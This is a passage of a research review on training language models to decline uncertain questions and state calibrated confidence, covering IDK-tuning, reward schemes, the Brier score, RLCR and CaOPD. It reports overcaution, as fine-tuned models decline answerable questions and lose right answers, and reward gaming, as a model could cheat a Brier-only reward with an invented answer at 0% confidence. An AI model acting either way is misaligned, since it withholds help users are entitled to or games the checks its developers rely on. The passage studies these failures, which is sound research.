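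Developers may not need correct answers. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) had each of six models answer the training questions and calculated the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer. They made "I'm not sure" the target for the answers with the lowest averages and kept the model's own answer as the target for the others. Unlike the factor in IDK-tuning, this measure would flag the hospital's months, since a month with a probability of one-twelfth has a low log-probability even if no other month is more likely.

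The table gives the results for four of the models. The last column assumes that the untrained models answered every question.

| Model | Wrong answers, untrained | Wrong answers, trained with labels | Wrong answers, trained without labels | Questions answered, trained without labels | Right answers per 100 questions, before and after training without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% | 56, 32 |
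| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% | 29, 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% | 42, 16 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% | 24, 6 |

The wrong-answer rates are percentages of the questions each model answered. Asaria and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference between training with and without labels for any of the six models, but with 700 test questions and one training run each, they could have missed a small difference.

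A control model tested whether extra practice on the difficult questions would help. It trained on the same low-confidence questions with extra weight, but its targets were answers instead of "I'm not sure". It gave about as many wrong answers as the untrained model and declined almost nothing, so the change of target mattered, not the extra weight. However, this test used only 250 questions and a cruder way of marking answers. No model was trained with the low-confidence questions left out, so the study can't show whether replacing these answers works better than masking them.

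Models give some wrong answers with too much confidence for the method to flag. In the study's error analysis, which apparently used a more permissive threshold than the table, this happened on 36% of all questions. Training then reinforces these errors, because the model's own answer remains the target. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined only answers to which two models gave an average probability of at least 0.95. Discarding the least certain fifth of these raised accuracy by just 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points.

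### Declining too often

With this approach, Llama-3.1-8B lost more than 40% of its right answers and Qwen3-1.7B lost about three-quarters, as the last column of the table shows. Asaria and colleagues chose these settings to match the version trained with labels, which also declined most questions, so the loss isn't specific to training without labels.

Fine-tuned models may decline to answer even when the prompt contains the answer. An and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B questions along with passages that contained the correct answer.

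| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.8% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 61.0% | 11.8% | 27.2% |
| All questions, labelled by the classifier | 67.3% | 13.0% | 19.7% |
| Only questions far from the dividing line | 51.5% | 9.2% | 39.3% |

The model trained on their filtered questions gave the fewest wrong answers, but lost about one right answer for each wrong one it avoided. Using the classifier's labels without the filter avoided 16 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost only four right ones. A version of the filtered method that read the model's internal state after its answer, instead of before, did slightly better than the last row, with 55.8% right and 9.2% wrong. Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. An and colleagues also varied the share of "I don't know" targets in a training set of fixed size. Raising the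 share reduced both wrong and right answers, and they conclude that this kind of training can't eliminate both false answers and unnecessary refusals.

Similar differences appear between released models. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama gave false descriptions of 30.0% and Gemma of 58.7%, because Llama declined more often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, but the refusal rate alone doesn't show whether this reflects good judgement about hard questions or excessive caution.

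*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) argues that some refusals come from the format of the question. A model may choose an "Unknown" option when it could have picked the right answer. The study attributes this mainly to supervised fine-tuning and secondarily to reinforcement learning. If so, adding many admissions of ignorance to a fine-tuning set could teach a model to prefer this safe-looking reply even when it knows the answer.

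### New topics and new facts

Evidence on whether learned refusals carry over to other subjects is mixed. An and colleagues trained only on TriviaQA, and their method also beat R-Tuning on search-engine questions, science questions and SimpleQA. R-Tuning transferred unevenly to subjects absent from training. It was scored on how well a model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. On one dataset, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 77.3 with R-Tuning, compared with 64.1 with ordinary fine-tuning, but a 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.6, compared with 78.1.

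In *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025) taught models to decline questions about chosen concepts. The models declined more than 80% of questions about those concepts, but the rate was 19% lower for narrower concepts within them. The models learned to avoid topics, which needn't involve judging their own knowledge. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that later training can undo what a model has learned about declining.

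Developers who reuse the relabelled data for a larger model may also teach it to decline questions it can answer, because "I don't know who won the tournament" is true only of a particular model at a particular time. "Month not recorded" avoids this problem because it is true for any model that sees only the patient's record.

The same could happen if a model learns to decline the tournament question and is later trained on an article that names the winner. The relabelling experiments don't test this case. If the refusal depends on an internal signal of what the model knows, as Kang and colleagues' earlier results suggest, learning the fact might switch the refusal off. But if the model has memorised "I don't know" as the reply to that question, it may keep giving that reply. If the model were also trained on the question with the true answer, and both targets were equally common, cross-entropy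 would be lowest when each had a probability of one half, so the model would decline in half of its samples despite knowing the answer.

One way around this is to use invented facts, which a model can't have learned elsewhere. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (2024) first trains a model on some invented facts in many wordings and others in few, and leaves the rest out. It then uses "I don't know" as the target only for questions about those that were rare or left out. No question about a real fact has this target, so the model is never trained to decline a question that it might already be able to answer.

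### Paying for an honest refusal

Cross-entropy makes a model imitate the frequency of "I don't know" in its training targets. Reinforcement learning can make declining the best choice whenever the model's chance of being right is too low. Suppose a right answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 3, and declining earns nothing. If the model is right with probability p, its average reward for answering is:

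2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

This is positive only if p is above 0.6. The hospital's model, with a one-in-twelve chance of naming the right month, would average −2.58 points by answering, so it should always decline. But if declining also loses 3 points, answering scores higher on average whenever p is above zero.

Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with each of these schemes. On MMLU the model could choose one of four answers or a fifth option for declining, and on TriviaQA it could say "I don't know". Both versions favoured the right answer on familiar questions. As questions became less familiar, the model guessed more often if it had lost 3 points for declining in training, and declined more often if it had lost nothing. The two schemes differed only in the reward for declining, so this is good evidence that rewards can control whether a model guesses.

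For biographies and other long responses, developers often use a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's output. Kang and colleagues found that the reward model can also guess when it scores unfamiliar statements. It tended to score new ones as true if all the unfamiliar statements in its training data were true, and as false if they were all false. A reward model that overrates unfamiliar claims would encourage the first model to make things up. They found that training the reward model to avoid such overestimates made the first model's long responses more factual.

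### How tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models resemble a scheme in which a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. Under this scheme, guessing has a higher expected score than declining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric might still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing invented details.

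"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A right answer would score 1, declining would score 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the probability of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points for 0.9. For 0.75 it is 3 points, although the paper gives 2, which would fit a threshold of two-thirds.

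With a 1-point penalty, o4-mini would lose its narrow lead over gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, scoring −51 to the newer model's −4.

Some school examinations and hallucination tests have penalized wrong answers for years. Kalai and colleagues also want the threshold stated, because the right level of caution depends on the penalty and no single model could be best for every hidden one. A tester could then vary the threshold and check whether the model declines to answer when it should, without asking it for a percentage. They want these penalties in the main benchmarks, including those for programming, since developers can ignore a separate hallucination test.

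The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only what a test rewards. It explains the behaviour of released models only to the extent that developers train towards such tests, and they rarely disclose how much they do. Some prominent comparisons already penalise wrong answers, and several leading models of 2026 decline many questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) locates the incentive in training itself. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers discourages declining, even if developers ignore leaderboards. The fall in abstention after reasoning training is consistent with this, but doesn't show that the reward caused it.

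Another objection is that a threshold helps only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. Suppose it is 95% confident in an answer in a category where it is right 70% of the time. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so its confidence implies an average gain of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9, or 0.5 points, but its actual average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 9, or −2.0. A test with that penalty would reveal the overconfidence without correcting it. Training with the same penalty could teach the model to decline such questions, provided it can distinguish them from those it usually gets right.

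### Trials of rewards with three outcomes

Researchers have tried separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and refusals since at least 2019. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) credits a study from that year with improving precision in question answering, and applies the idea to modern language models. *KARL* (2026) reviews recent methods and finds that such rewards reduce false answers but still cause unnecessary refusals and lower overall accuracy. It also describes an indirect approach that trains a model to search for information when unsure, then counts each attempted search as a refusal when no search tool is available.

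A model can decline more often without getting better at judging when to decline, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares models that answer the same share of questions. One is TruthRL, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to decline. The other is the model before that training, with its least confident answers discarded.

TruthRL made fewer errors on average. But its advantage in separating right answers from wrong ones shrank as the researchers used better measures of confidence for the untrained model, and with the best measure it disappeared on average. The remaining advantage came from better answers rather than better decisions about when to decline. The researchers therefore propose training the model to give better answers and using a separate threshold to decide when it should decline. A hospital could then set a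 high threshold for appointments and a lower one for general health information without retraining the model.

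## Training a model to state how sure it is

A model that declines to answer withholds any partial information it has. Suppose 60% of a hospital's follow-up appointments are in March and the rest are spread evenly over the other eleven months, at about 3.6% each. With a confidence threshold of 75%, the model would decline for every patient, while with a threshold of 50% it would write "Follow-up in March" in every letter and be wrong in 40% of them. A hedge such as "probably March (60%)" gives the information without presenting it as a fact. A patient planning a trip could then choose June, when the chance of a clash is 3.6%, whereas "I don't know" would give them no reason to prefer June to March.

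Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, describe a similar case, in which a model is 60% sure of a diagnosis. If the model says so, the doctor has a plausible diagnosis and a rough idea of how far to trust it, whereas a refusal provides neither. Hedging also lets readers decide for themselves when an answer is certain enough to act on, since some decisions need more certainty than others.

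### The Brier score

To train a model to hedge honestly, developers need a score that is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability. A common choice is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = (stated confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and lower scores are better. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the average score is:

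p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model's statement affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. The table shows this for the answer "March", which is right for 60% of patients.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
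| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Like cross-entropy, the Brier score is strictly proper, but developers can apply it to a percentage that the reader sees.

### Early methods

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, taught GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They had it answer 100 questions of each type and calculated the share it got right. They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples, each with a question, GPT-3's own answer and, as the target confidence, the share for that type of question. These targets were crude, since easy and hard questions of the same type got the same one. "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low confidence because GPT-3 got most products of two-digit numbers wrong.

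After being trained to state its confidence on addition and subtraction questions, GPT-3 was moderately well calibrated on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 16.4 points, compared with 31.1 for a baseline that gave every question the same confidence, chosen to fit the training questions best. On multiplication and division, GPT-3 did worse than the baseline, with a gap of 19.0 points against 8.5. Lin and colleagues describe both results as reasonable generalisation, which seems too favourable for the second.

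Band and colleagues extended the idea to whole paragraphs. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. Their training has two stages:

1. The model writes many paragraphs on the same subject. A second model summarises them in one paragraph, stating each claim with a confidence based on how often it appeared. The first model is then fine-tuned on these summaries.
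2. The model writes new paragraphs. Another model, standing in for a human reader, uses each one to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct answer.

One study trained Llama 2 7B on trivia questions to state how sure it is. Readers of its paragraphs made much better calibrated forecasts than readers of paragraphs from a version trained only to be factual, with similar or higher accuracy. This held for both human and simulated readers. Calibration also improved on science questions and biographies, which were not in the training data. Part of the accuracy gain on biographies came from making less precise claims, which are easier to get right.

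### A Brier term in the reward

A model trained only to minimise its Brier score could cheat by naming a month that doesn't exist and stating a confidence of 0%. It would get a perfect score every time. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore reward both accuracy and calibration. Their method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR):

reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

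Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states the true probability p that its answer is right, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². This is 0.36 for March, about 0.001 for any other month and zero for the invented month, so the model earns the most reward on average by giving its most likely answer and stating that answer's true probability.

Replacing the Brier term with a logarithmic one would break this guarantee. An honest "March, 60%" would then average −0.07, while an invented month at 0% would score zero. The relative weight of the two parts also matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a weighted version of the reward. If accuracy had only a tenth of the weight, the honest answer would average 0.74 and the invented month 0.90. Accuracy needs at least half the weight to rule out such cheating in general. The guide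 also notes that the reward gives the model an incentive to be calibrated but doesn't guarantee that it will be.

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. A third of the examples had both paragraphs in the context, a third were missing one, and a third were missing both, so the context often didn't determine the answer. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote its reasoning and an answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score. After RLCR, its expected calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers.

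Most of this improvement came from the reward. When the researchers asked the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty too, its calibration error fell only to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. A model can therefore train on answers that its context doesn't determine and still learn to state how doubtful they are.

The reinforcement-learning algorithm can undermine a proper score. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict chance outcomes and found that GRPO made them highly overconfident, while two other algorithms left them well calibrated. The study traced this to the way GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group of attempts. Suppose a model predicts whether an appointment is in March, and 60% of appointments are. Each March appointment raises the model's stated probability, and each of the others lowers it. Under a proper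 score, these changes balance when the model states 60%. Dividing by the spread makes every change about the same size, so the 60% that are increases outweigh the 40% that are decreases whatever probability the model states, and its confidence drifts towards 100%.

### Replacing the teacher's confidence

To keep a student in self-distillation from copying confidence that only its teacher's solution justifies, Zhang and colleagues propose calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), which changes only the confidence figure:

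1. The student attempts a question several times without seeing the solution. A checker marks the attempts, and the share that is right becomes the measured success rate. Eight attempts were enough in their tests.
2. The student writes another attempt, ending with a stated confidence. Software overwrites this figure with the success rate.
3. The teacher receives the question and a worked solution. Software overwrites the confidence in that solution, usually close to 1.0, with the same success rate.
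4. Both models compute next-token probabilities along the revised attempt, and training moves the student's towards the teacher's.

If three of eight attempts are right, for example, the new confidence is 0.375. The student still learns the reasoning from a teacher that sees the solution, but it learns a confidence based on its own results. The student keeps making new attempts during training, so the target rises as it improves.

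Zhang and colleagues tested CaOPD on Qwen3-8B with science questions. With SDFT alone (self-distillation from an expert's demonstration), the model's average confidence was 97.2%, 48.1 points above its accuracy. With CaOPD added, its accuracy was almost unchanged at 50.0%, but its average confidence fell to 38.2%. This was 11.8 points below its accuracy, so CaOPD had overcorrected and made the model underconfident.

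The calibration error fell from 0.486 to 0.266. If the model had been underconfident at every level of confidence, the error would have equalled the 11.8-point gap, or 0.118. The error was higher than that, so the model was still overconfident about some answers. The chance that a right answer had a strictly higher confidence than a wrong one rose from about 0.39 to 0.60, so CaOPD did more than lower every confidence score.

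With CaOPD, Qwen3-8B ended up underconfident by 0.7 to 11.8 points across both forms of self-distillation and both tasks. Olmo-3-7B stayed overconfident by 8.1 to 22.7 points in all four of its comparisons, though less so than without CaOPD.

CaOPD measures how often the model gets a question right, not how likely a particular answer is to be right, and averages can hide this weakness. Suppose the hospital's model samples the month it gives and names March 60% of the time. About 60% of its attempts succeed for a patient with a March appointment, but only 3.6% do for a patient with an appointment in another month. Averaged over all patients, the target confidence is 37% whichever month the answer names, so the model can't learn from it to state 60% after "March" and 3.6% after "June". RLCR can teach the model to do this because its reward compares each confidence with the answer it accompanies.

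*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the choice of confidence target matters. Its method, DCPO, uses a target that combines the success rate on the question with whether the particular answer was right. When the researchers used only the success rate, the average calibration error on mathematics problems rose from 0.128 to 0.209.

### What calibration costs in accuracy

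Zhang and colleagues argue that methods like RLCR make models less accurate. Two other groups with competing methods report the same. Ma's group proposes DCPO, which applies the reward for correctness only to the reasoning and answer, and the reward for calibration only to the stated confidence. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) propose CoCal, which trains a small separate network to estimate confidence from the model's internal state. By contrast, *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), which proposes a variant of RLCR, found no loss of accuracy on a medical exam.

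| Study | Method it proposes | Test | Accuracy, ordinary reinforcement learning | Accuracy, RLCR | Accuracy, proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | RLCR | Missing paragraphs | 63.0% | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues | RLCR | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | CaOPD | Science | 74.5% | 65.8% | 80.3% |
| Ma and colleagues | DCPO | Mathematics | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
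| Ni and colleagues | CoCal | Mathematics | 63.8% | 53.9% | 63.8% |
| *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* | RLCR variant | Medical exam | 63.1% | 64.0% | 61.8% |

RLCR's inventors report a loss of less than one point, while developers of rival methods report losses of about four to ten. Researchers may put more effort into tuning their own method than a rival's, but the studies also used different models and tasks, so we can't tell from the table how large RLCR's loss is.

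Some of the apparent drop in accuracy comes from asking for a confidence at all. When the prompt also asked for a confidence, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning got 57.4% right in Ma's experiments and 60.2% in Ni's. RLCR scored 0.9 points below that baseline in Ma's experiments and 6.3 points below it in Ni's. For CaOPD's high score, a fairer baseline is the same self-distillation without CaOPD, because self-distillation gives the teacher access to solutions. That baseline reached 80.6%, so the change in confidence lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

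Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration. Suppose a model is overconfident but still tends to state higher confidence when it is right. Training for accuracy makes its high-confidence answers more common, which raises its average confidence. Training for calibration has to lower that average, and one way to do so is to make low-confidence answers more common, even though they are more often wrong. This doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' proof, which concerns the best possible result, not how training gets there. CoCal avoids the conflict because it leaves the model's own training unchanged, but for the same reason it doesn't improve the confidence the model states in its text.

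### Which claim is doubtful?

RLCR and CaOPD each produce one confidence score after an answer, which works for a short question. But a hospital letter might contain a drug name that is 99% likely to be right and a month that is 60% likely. If the letter ended with "Confidence: 60%", the patient wouldn't know which of them to check. *LoVeC* (2025) instead trains models to attach a score to each factual statement as they write.

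Stating a confidence level for every claim makes a text harder to read. In Band and colleagues' sample biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, six of the seven sentences contain an expression of confidence, such as "I estimate with 75% confidence". If a letter had as many hedges, a reader could miss the one about the appointment.

### Hedges that don't track knowledge

A model can also learn to hedge out of habit. If it is right half the time, it can write "50% sure" after every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but this doesn't help anyone tell which answers are wrong. Stated confidence can also cluster at the extremes. When Ni and colleagues trained a model with RLCR, more than 99% of its stated confidences on one mathematics competition fell into the lowest or highest bin.

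Without special training, the confidence models state is often uninformative. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models stated an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of their quality. It also cites a 2025 study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when users sounded anxious, although a user's tone isn't evidence about the answer.

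Training doesn't always make a model's stated confidence reliable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that training a small model to state how far its sampled answers agreed failed a preregistered test. It also cites earlier work in which stated confidence was close to chance at separating right from wrong answers, while simple classifiers reading the model's internal state scored 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions (0.5 is chance). *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that models contain information about their accuracy that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. That study reduced calibration error by estimating accuracy from the internal state and steering the stated confidence to match.

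### What readers do with a hedge

An accurate hedge helps only if readers take it into account. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which people relied on a model more or less depending on how confident it seemed. Because of this, reliable expressions of uncertainty could improve people's accuracy, but misplaced confidence is harmful. According to research cited in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), people seldom check answers systematically, and a confident tone leads them to overestimate how reliable the answers are.

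Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore what they already knew about the answers. Their results therefore show that people can turn a hedged paragraph into sensible probabilities when asked, but not that they would do so in everyday use. A patient who reads "probably March" as "March" has a 40% chance of planning for the wrong month. If the model gives a percentage only on request, many people will never see one, because few users ask.

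### Calibration on new subjects

RLCR's calibration error was 0.03 on the questions it trained on but averaged 0.21 on six other datasets, which was still much lower than the 0.46 for ordinary reinforcement learning. On unfamiliar subjects, the model sometimes gave different answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 100%, although only one answer could be right.

One reason calibration fails to carry over may be that a model keeps the level of confidence that suited the difficulty of its training problems. Ni and colleagues trained a model with RLCR on mathematics and then tested it on factual questions. Its average confidence was 59.7% on mathematics and 61.9% on the factual questions, but its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 31.2%, and its calibration error rose from 0.105 to 0.354. Lin and colleagues saw the opposite error in GPT-3, which was underconfident on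 new questions that were easier than those in its training.

CaOPD's improvement in calibration also transfers only partly to new subjects. After training on software tool use with CaOPD, Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.358 on chemistry questions, compared with 0.599 for SDFT alone. Further training on chemistry reduced CaOPD's error to 0.126. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning, also improved calibration on new subjects but did not eliminate errors.

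*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a 200-question multiple-choice test, found that calibration generally improved with model size and longer reasoning, but that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

The hospital's model could fail in the same way at another hospital. If appointments there were spread evenly over the year, "probably March (60%)" would be right for only one patient in twelve. The second hospital would have to check the model's stated confidence against its own appointments before relying on it.
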